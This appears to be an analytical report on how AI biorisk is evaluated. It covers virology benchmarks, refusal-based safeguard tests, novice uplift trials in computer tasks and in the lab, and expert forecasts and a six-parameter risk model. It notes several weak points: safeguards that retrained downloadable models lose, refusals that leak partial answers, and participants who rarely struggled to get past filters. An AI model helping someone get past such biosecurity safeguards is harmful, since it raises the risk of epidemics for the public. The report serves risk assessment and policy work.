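Automation should help keep the ratings current, but they would still depend just as much on written descriptions. It could make that problem worse if the language model repeated developers' claims unchecked or missed a tool with an unremarkable abstract. RAND could test for this by running the software on the 57 tools that experts have already scored. If it flagged all 13 red tools and 20 others, it would be good enough for a first screening, because the experts could discard the extra ones. It would be too unreliable to decide what the experts see if it missed three of the red tools.

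RAND is also planning a calculator for developers. It would estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and the developer's release plans, then point the developer to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. It would be most useful before a release, when the university group could still act on learning that its cheese program would be rated red as a download but only amber as a website.

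## What evaluation results can establish, and when they can be compared

Experts can still disagree about what the result means after a hands-on test of a highly ranked tool or model. The Frontier Model Forum sorts evaluations of language models by method and by subject. The methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies, including uplift studies. The subjects are general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and whether the model can do research or weapons work by itself.

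This grid makes gaps in testing easy to see. For example, a developer who has run six benchmarks of general knowledge and no test of automation has covered very little of the grid. But safeguard evaluations have no separate place in it and appear only as a variety of the other tests. NTI's working group on evaluation practice plans to give them their own category by sorting evaluations by what they test.

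### Capability evaluations and the Virology Capabilities Test

A high score shows that a system can do the test's tasks under the test's conditions. According to NTI, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators got the system to do its best. For example, if a dairy shows a model a blurred photograph of a cracked cheese rind and the model can't diagnose the problem, the result mostly reflects the quality of the photograph.

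Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only evaluations whose results are easy to compare over time and between companies. The best known in biosecurity is probably the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio launched in 2025 with 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. The test covers methods that someone could misuse but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

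When the test launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI reasoning models in science. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 scored higher than 94% of them. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

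The newest scores are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The report compares 13 models that anyone can download, including Reflection AI's own, Beam. It uses a revised version of the test, and only the 107 questions that don't need an image. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4% and Beam scored 52%, while experts had scored 21.1%.

AI models can therefore answer these questions much better than most specialists can. As Reflection AI acknowledges, the test doesn't directly assess whether a model is willing to help with something harmful, whether anyone could carry out its advice in a laboratory, or whether a user would do better with the model's help. *2025 in Review*, an account of the year from the test's makers at SecureBio (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into changes in real-world risk.

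Tests that give an AI agent tasks to carry out are closer to practice. One SecureBio test has nine tasks in which an agent plans a protein design and uses biological AI tools to carry it out. GPT-5.5 did about as well as other leading models when SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it refused so often that the attempts it did make showed little. Someone who saw only its low raw score might have thought the model couldn't do the tasks.

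### Safeguard evaluations

A good safeguard evaluation must check both that a model refuses harmful requests and that it answers harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. SecureBio's BioTIER test has 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. Reflection AI ran its own broader test, which covered many kinds of harm besides biological ones. In that test, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones.

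These results apply only to the safeguards in the tested set-up. People can download Beam for free and retrain it, so the 88.9% result for the copy that Reflection AI released is weak evidence about retrained copies.

A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused over 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it did answer. Refusals are reassuring while they last, but evaluators still need to know what the model could reveal if they failed.

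Counting refusals can also make safeguards look better than they are. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually steered dangerous requests towards safer subjects, but that its refusals sometimes contained parts of the answer. Its experts spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the model and did not systematically test whether a determined user could defeat the safeguards. SecureBio was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold, which seems right.

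### Uplift studies on computers

Uplift studies come closest to answering the question people care about, because they measure what users achieve. But the results depend on who the users are, what they try to do and what resources the comparison group has.

The RAND exercise described in the first section was an early example, and the Frontier Model Forum lists it as both a red-team exercise and a controlled study. RAND's participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the exercise partly measured the safeguards. Most other early trials were very small. Some had only eight to ten participants, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and the result contributed to stricter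 protections for Claude Opus 4.

Their own study was larger, with 57 participants, all novices in biology. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one longer computer task, with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025, and the most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

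The novices did much better with AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The eighth set was a long virology exercise, for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the most relevant scientific paper. That left less for the AI to find, but a mistake in the instructions and some refusals make this result hard to interpret.

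With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large effect, an increase by a factor of roughly three and a half. The headline finding is that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it.

There are reasons to be careful with the study by Zhang and colleagues. The written results come from only ten people, and some participants had experience testing AI models or writing prompts, which most novices don't. SecureBio makes several of the tests, and its staff were among the co-authors. The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than a proper safeguard evaluation because people may not mention a difficulty.

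AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to AI. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. Many of the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

None of this shows whether a novice could do the physical laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with the largest trial of its kind so far. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked.

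For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of the kind used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI models had their safety filters off. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

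The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but two more successes would have raised its completion rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. Its completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

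Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial expecting 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, and they calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses more of the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. (The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence.) Their estimate for completing all three central tasks is 1.32, not 1.42 cubed. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

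Other results also favour AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without it.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase in success, for novices using mid-2025 models. It neither shows nor rules out an effect big enough to worry about, because both a doubling and no effect lie well inside the interval. With only nine successes, the trial is not proof that AI fails to help novices.

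The trial is also out of date. Developers have since replaced all the models it used, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

### Why high test scores and weak laboratory effects can both be true

The two uplift studies used many of the same models, so progress in AI can't explain why one found a large effect and the other did not. Their tasks differed. A model's answer about a failed experiment helps a novice only if the novice notices the failure, describes it properly, recognises a good answer and can act on it.

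Experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms and the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, although several tasks depended on how something looked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one.

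The models also made mistakes that the participants couldn't catch. The models gave good instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task. The AI group asked for its materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. The heaviest users of AI did not succeed more often at cell culture.

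When a task has several steps, a large improvement on one step can also be hard to detect in the final result. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance of working out the dairy's recipe, a 50% chance of making the curd properly and a 10% chance of ripening the cheese without cracking the rind. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%. An AI model that always gets the recipe right would get full marks on a benchmark of recipes and double the beginner's chance of finishing to 5%. In a trial with forty beginners in each group, the dairy would expect one finished cheese without AI and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

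Hong and colleagues say that benchmarks may overestimate how useful a model is to an untrained novice, while their trial may underestimate what a more practised user could do. Both studies tested only novices, so they can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who would have fewer problems at the bench and be more likely to catch a model's mistakes. SecureBio thought that GPT-5.5's tendency to give general direction but withhold practical detail probably limits its value to novices, though the model might still help experienced people.

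### When two results can be compared

NTI's group defines an evaluation result as the performance of a particular system under a particular procedure. The system includes the model, its instructions, its reasoning effort (how much computing it does before it answers), its tools and its safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the evaluators' access, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

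Suppose the dairy runs the same model on its fifty failed cheeses four times and changes one thing each time. (The scores are invented.)

| Reasoning effort | Tools | Scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | Every cause of failure must be right | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Maximum | None | Every cause of failure must be right | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Maximum | A searchable cheese handbook | Every cause of failure must be right | 31 of 50 (62%) |
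| Maximum | A searchable cheese handbook | Half a mark for a partly right answer | 36 of 50 (72%) |

If one evaluator published the 40% and another the 72%, readers would think the scores came from two different models, one much better than the other. The evaluators could prevent this by publishing their settings. The dairy should pay most attention to the 62%, because a rival would use the maximum setting and could buy the handbook, and half-right advice might still leave a cracked rind.

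Two equal scores can be just as misleading. GPT-5.5 and Beam both have 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test:

| | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 52.0% | 52% |
| Questions | 322, many with images | 107, text only, from the revised test |
| Runs | At least ten | Three |
| Evaluator | SecureBio | Its developer |

These figures do not show which model has more knowledge of virology. Text questions may be easier or harder for a model than questions about pictures, and the revision may also have changed the difficulty.

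SecureBio's results for one of its own tests show that the problem can arise even with a single evaluator. In April it reported that the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World-Class Biology, a test of very specialised knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the later model 68% and puts it about nine points above GPT-5.5, although it is about fifteen points above the April score. Perhaps the released GPT-5.5 did better than the pre-release version, but a reader who combined the two reports would misjudge how fast the models were improving.

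How refusals are scored can also change a ranking. On World-Class Biology, Beam came eighth among the 13 models when Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers and sixth when it left them out. Leaving refusals out seems fairer if the aim is to measure what a model knows, but each model is then scored on its own set of questions, and a model that refuses the hardest ones will look better than it is. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran 111 tasks on 22 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Opus 5 led on one measure of success, while Grok 4.6 led on another that counted refusals as failures. It is best to report scores with and without refusals, along with the refusal rate.

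SecureBio has also been unable to compare some results. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful BioTIER prompts than GPT-5.4 did, but only the GPT-5.4 test included the model's safety filters. The filters might account for the entire difference.

Sometimes a test changes but keeps its name. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions for its report on o3. That made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that o3's score could not be compared with other models' scores on the original. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows a better way to learn from a change. It describes running the same two sets of biology questions with and without tools, so that readers can see what the tools add.

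The simplest solution is for one organisation to test every model in the same way. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard of its scores for models from nine companies, all tested with identical configurations. This is much better than comparing the companies' own reports, but a set-up that suits one model may hold another back. Reflection AI instead used each model's recommended settings and highest reasoning effort. Identical settings are fairer for comparing models, but the best settings for each model are more useful for judging misuse, because a malicious user can choose whichever settings work best.

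NTI's group plans to work out what evaluators must keep the same and which differences they need only report. Where published results can't support a comparison, it intends to say so and to identify the study that would determine whether they are comparable. It also recognises that even full reporting of how two tests differed can't show that they measure the same ability.

### How a score can mislead

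Even a single score with all its settings published can be a poor measure of a model's abilities. NTI's group plans to examine several ways this can happen.

A test has **construct validity** if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The warning sign is a good score that doesn't carry over to the real task, which seems to have happened when novices used AI in the laboratory. Evaluators can check for this by running part of a test with physical equipment. In one of SecureBio's tests, a model writes code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a follow-up with a real robot, in which a human assistant gave the model live photographs. This is a sensible check, though a robot that follows code avoids most of the problems beginners have when working by hand.

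**Repeatability.** A test is repeatable if it gives about the same score with another run, another grader or a similar set of questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin this small probably describes the variation between runs with the same questions. A new set of questions would add more. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions is at most

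√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 52% on 322 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. With Reflection AI's 107 questions, the standard error is about 4.8 points. Comparisons between models on the same questions are more reliable than these figures suggest, because a hard question is usually hard for all of them, but close rankings still mean very little. On SecureBio's 200-question test of molecular biology, five of Reflection AI's 13 models scored between 51.8% and 52.3%, a range of about one question.

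**Contamination.** A test is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data, or if human participants can look them up. One sign is a much better score on old, public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found some of the exact questions online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one public test and asked people not to look at the answers to another. Keeping questions private reduces this problem.

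A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer tell them apart. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that two models got perfect scores on the robot task in every run, and a third model did so on a DNA design task. Models can still score higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, but comparing them with experts barely distinguishes them on that test or on SecureBio's other question sets. All 13 of Reflection AI's models beat the expert score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, so beating experts on it no longer separates strong models from weak ones.

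**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation is weak when evaluators fail to get a model's best performance. The sign is a score that jumps after a small change to the prompt, tools or settings. Reflection AI found one trivial cause. Models were instructed to put their answer after a dollar sign, which was only a placeholder, and some copied the dollar sign. The software then treated clear answers as missing until the company corrected it. Human users can also fail to get a model's best performance, as happened with the novices who did worse than the AI models they were using.

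Weak elicitation lowers a model's score and contamination raises it, so an evaluator can't assume that the score is either a lower or an upper limit on the model's ability. A model might have memorised some of the questions and lost marks on others because of a formatting error.

### What a report of a result should contain

For the laboratory trial, the reporting template that NTI's group is preparing might look like this.

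| Field | Entry for Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|
| Objective | To find out whether AI helps novices complete laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus |
| System | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off and internet access |
| Procedure | 153 novices in two random groups, 39 sessions, judges who did not know the groups, internet without AI as the baseline |
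| Results | 4 of 77 finished the central tasks with AI and 5 of 76 without; later estimate of 1.42 times for a typical task |
| Assumptions | Separate, partly simplified tasks are a fair substitute for the whole process |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 0.24 to 2.62 for finishing the central tasks and 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task |
| Limitations | Few completions; participants had a ready-made laboratory and did not have to obtain materials; older models |
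| Intended decision use | A baseline for policy discussion, not an estimate of the worst case |

The second row is difficult to fill in because participants could switch between models as they liked, and new ones became available during the trial. The result therefore applies to a changing mixture of models and can't show that any one of them is safe. The last row is probably the most useful, because it would stop people from quoting a result for a purpose it can't serve.

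STREAM, the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts, is more detailed. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how evaluators elicited the model's performance, the results, the human baseline and the interpretation. Some criteria cover things that NTI's fields don't name. For example, a developer should report what result would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before the release, and whether anybody disagreed. The first would answer thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's threshold for Mythos 5.2.

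STREAM's criteria are for benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance for uplift studies, while NTI's template is meant to cover all three kinds of study. Both assess how well a test is described, so a developer could complete every field for a test that doesn't measure anything useful.

If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checks three model reports against STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details with such bodies. An outside body may therefore have seen evidence that a thin public report omits, but other readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

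### Applying one finding to a decision

People who agree on what a study found may still disagree about what to do. NTI's group plans an exercise in which all its members apply the same finding, real or hypothetical, to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release under stated assumptions. The organisers will then try to work out why the answers differ. Members may interpret the evidence differently, have different threat models or users in mind, or work for organisations with different thresholds for acting.

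Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe each use the laboratory trial to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, and all three say no. Anna thinks the trial shows that AI doesn't help novices. Ben thinks AI probably helps a little, but he assumes that only approved laboratories will have the model. Chloe agrees with Ben about the evidence and assumes a public release, but her company strengthens safeguards only if AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success.

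All three give the same answer, so a vote would record a consensus. But if a new trial found that AI made success three times as likely, Anna and Chloe would probably change their minds and Ben would not. If the company decided to release the model to everyone, only Ben would have to reconsider. The exercise should ask for people's reasons even when they agree.

It should also help to show which disagreements more testing could settle. A larger trial might persuade Anna, but it wouldn't settle whether a doubling is the right threshold, because that depends on how much risk Chloe's company is willing to accept. The evaluators in NTI's group may not set those thresholds, so it would be worth inviting a few people who do.

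## Estimating how much a capability changes the risk

Chloe's company acts only if AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success, but it chose that threshold without knowing how much a doubling would change the chance of a catastrophe. No evaluation can show that by itself. Some researchers have asked specialists to estimate the probability directly, while others have divided an attack into stages and estimated each one.

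### Asking for a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute ran what it calls the largest survey of experts on this question, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

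The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Scenario | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

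The reduction to 0.4% is from 1.25%, not 1.5%. It assumes that companies keep the weights of leading models private and stop users from getting round the models' refusals, and that major economies make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. By November 2026 anyone could download models that answered more than half of the virology test's text questions, so keeping the weights of leading models private no longer restricts access to that ability.

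Taken literally, the medians also imply that a good score on a written test is slightly more worrying than half of all non-experts being able to make a virus, which can't be right. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that the experts were giving rough impressions of "much worse than now" rather than carefully calculating the risk in each scenario.

A conditional forecast doesn't measure cause and effect either. If the dairy's owner heard that a rival had won a cheese prize, she might think it more likely that the rival could copy her cheese, even though winning taught the rival nothing. Similarly, an expert who imagines AI beating virologists by early 2026 may also imagine faster progress in everything else. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% includes some of the risk from that other progress.

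### Forecasts that events have tested

Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team on the virology test in April 2025, a few months after the survey. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030.

The experts' answers therefore implied that the risk for 2028 had risen to about 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues began a follow-up survey after o3's result, and the median was 0.3% again. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports this survey, which questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The two surveys questioned different mixes of people, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, people seem to raise their estimates much more when they imagine a milestone than when a model reaches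 it.

The follow-up also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial of 153 novices, before anyone knew the result.

| Share completing all three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help with laboratory work. Their forecasts therefore can't be corrected by assuming that they are always too optimistic or always too pessimistic about AI.

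After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also gave the estimate they would make if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median was 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate would roughly double their first estimate. For Chloe's company, this suggests that doubling the success rate would raise the overall risk by much less than a factor of two.

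The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round of the follow-up, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed in the second round. Parry and colleagues regard this as growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so some of them may simply have moved closer to the others' answers.

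### A formula with six parameters

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, divides the problem into parts. He works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit known as GovAI, and was also one of the authors of the institute's 2025 survey. He considers only "lone wolves", meaning up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and defines an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000 people. His formula is:

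Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | Meaning | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| A: actors | People with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment | US figures on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world |
| L: laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | An earlier expert estimate, the institute's survey, error rates in fields such as surgery |
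| O: operational success | Share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | Records of terrorist plots, heists and assassination attempts, plus the survey |
| R: radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Terrorism case studies, rates of other rare violence, the survey |
| E: escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Conversations with experts and a 2016 study of risky virus research |
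| D: damage | Deaths if it does | Death tolls of natural epidemics |

The first four parameters differ between people with doctorates in laboratory biology ("biologists" below), people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and others. These are Righetti's central figures, multiplied out:

| | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
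| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to do it (A × L × O) | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| R, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Expected attacks per year with AI | 0.0121 | 0.0343 | 0.0104 |

The expected attacks without AI add up to 0.0081 a year, or about one every 120 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%.

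The last row applies if AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a trial, and expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. In that case, Righetti raises the estimated chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11% for science graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists and from 0.1% to 1% for others. He also assumes that science graduates and others would be twice as willing to try, because they would know their chances had improved. These changes raise the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1.1%.

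Righetti's published results are 0.15% and 1.05%. They differ slightly from these products because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each parameter from a range. His estimate of deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, he estimates that the chance would rise only to 1.3%, but that deaths would rise to 52,000 a year because the epidemics would be deadlier.

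Nearly half of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that more people would try, rather than from AI making people more able. If willingness stayed the same, the yearly chance would rise to only 0.7%. He leaves operational success unchanged because he expects the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage to cancel out the benefit of AI help with planning.

### The guesses that matter most

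Changing one parameter at a time shows which ones deserve the most scrutiny. In the next table, each parameter varies across Righetti's 90% range while the others stay at their central values. His assumptions about what AI would change also stay fixed.

| Parameter | Range | Yearly chance without AI | Increase with AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness of biologists | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.25% | 0.9 to 2.1 |
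| Willingness of science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.44% | 0.4 to 6.9 |
| Number of biologists | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.36% | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Biologists' laboratory success | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Chance of escalation | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% | 0.5 to 1.9 |

The risk today depends most on how many trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic. The increase from AI depends most on how many science graduates would want to, because they are the people AI would newly enable. Better evaluations of models can't answer either question, because neither is about AI or biology. Righetti thinks that government agencies with private information have the best chance of narrowing the range of estimates.

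For deaths, the size of the epidemic matters more still, since Righetti's range runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

Parameters can also reinforce one another. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success rate is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if their willingness to attack is raised to one in a million. Raising both results in more than 100,000 expected deaths a year. An expert group that studied skill and motive separately could therefore miss most of the danger.

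### Whether hands-on skill still protects

The parameter for laboratory success depends on how much tacit knowledge matters, which is a long-standing dispute. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make a bomb, and to earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they conclude that language models can describe much of what technical work needs to succeed. They then held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that each gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. In their view, models could already guide a motivated person.

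The conversations are good evidence that missing information is no longer much of an obstacle, but weaker evidence about skill, because a person still has to carry out the instructions. The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined individual can do difficult chemistry, but living material fails in different ways, and we can't infer much from one success about how many people tried and gave up.

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about who could make a known virus. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle if the virus was outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could do it with online resources and courses. Sceptics said new students need months to carry out a procedure, even with supervision. Others replied that much of the evidence that tacit knowledge matters comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have become simpler since.

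Problems with materials or organisation can also stop an attacker. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but failed several times with biological agents and turned to a chemical agent. Some experts suspected that the cult had not kept its equipment sterile. Still, many interviewees thought the obstacles outside the laboratory were easier to overcome than those inside it.

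Patience is another limit. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those willing to work for one month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If AI cut a year's work to three months, four times as many people might finish it, even if they gained no new skills.

Lack of tacit skill probably still stops most beginners. The laboratory trial supports this, since nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the central tasks. But an average over 153 novices is weak evidence about someone unusually able and persistent, and the trial used models from mid-2025. The need for tacit skill is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance of laboratory success, but not to set it to zero.

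*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin and colleagues, criticizes the existing studies more broadly, describing them as new, often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. It calls for analysis of the whole chain from a model's output to actual harm. Even a good study of one step can't establish the overall risk. Righetti's formula covers the whole chain, which is its main advantage over a benchmark. But it reduces each step to a single number per group, and several of those numbers are guesses.

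### How far to trust the numbers

No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so nobody can calculate a base rate, which is how often an event normally happens. The absence of such epidemics hardly narrows the range of plausible risks, because the probability of fifty years without one would be about 93% if the true yearly chance were 0.15%, and still about 60% if it were 1%. Events in 2028 are also unlikely to show which estimate was right, because the year will probably pass without such an epidemic whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

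*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defends such forecasts, calling those from an earlier tournament probably the best estimates available. The tournament's 170 participants, half superforecasters and half subject experts, made forecasts, debated the questions and then forecast again. The defence is fair, but the best available estimates can still be poor because, as with horizon scans, a good record on short-term questions is limited evidence of skill with very rare disasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen in the same tournament was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among experts on biological risk.

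Agreement between estimates can also be weaker evidence than it appears. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimates of the yearly chance were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, fairly close to his own. But they had read his draft first, which probably drew their answers towards his, and some of their individual 90% ranges still did not overlap. Righetti also used the institute's survey to choose several of his parameters, so his 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% are not independent estimates, and they describe different events. The survey's question was not limited to lone wolves and used a death threshold ten times higher.

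Multiplying the parameters compounds their errors. If each of the six parameters were too high by a factor of two, the answer would be too high by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If errors of that size were independent, some would cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 2^√6, or 5.5. The real error probably lies between these cases, because someone who overestimates how easy the laboratory work is may well overestimate how easy the rest is too.

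The choice of average also matters. Righetti's 2,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. His 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve, that range implies a mean of roughly 8,000. The mean is the right figure for comparing the cost of a safeguard with the deaths it might prevent, so using the median would undervalue the safeguard by a factor of about four.

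A median can describe a view that hardly anyone holds, as the amber rating for the cheese program did. When the institute asked whether known pathogen designs could cause an epidemic, the answers of both experts and superforecasters formed two separate clusters. Righetti gave that part of the survey little weight, which seems sensible.

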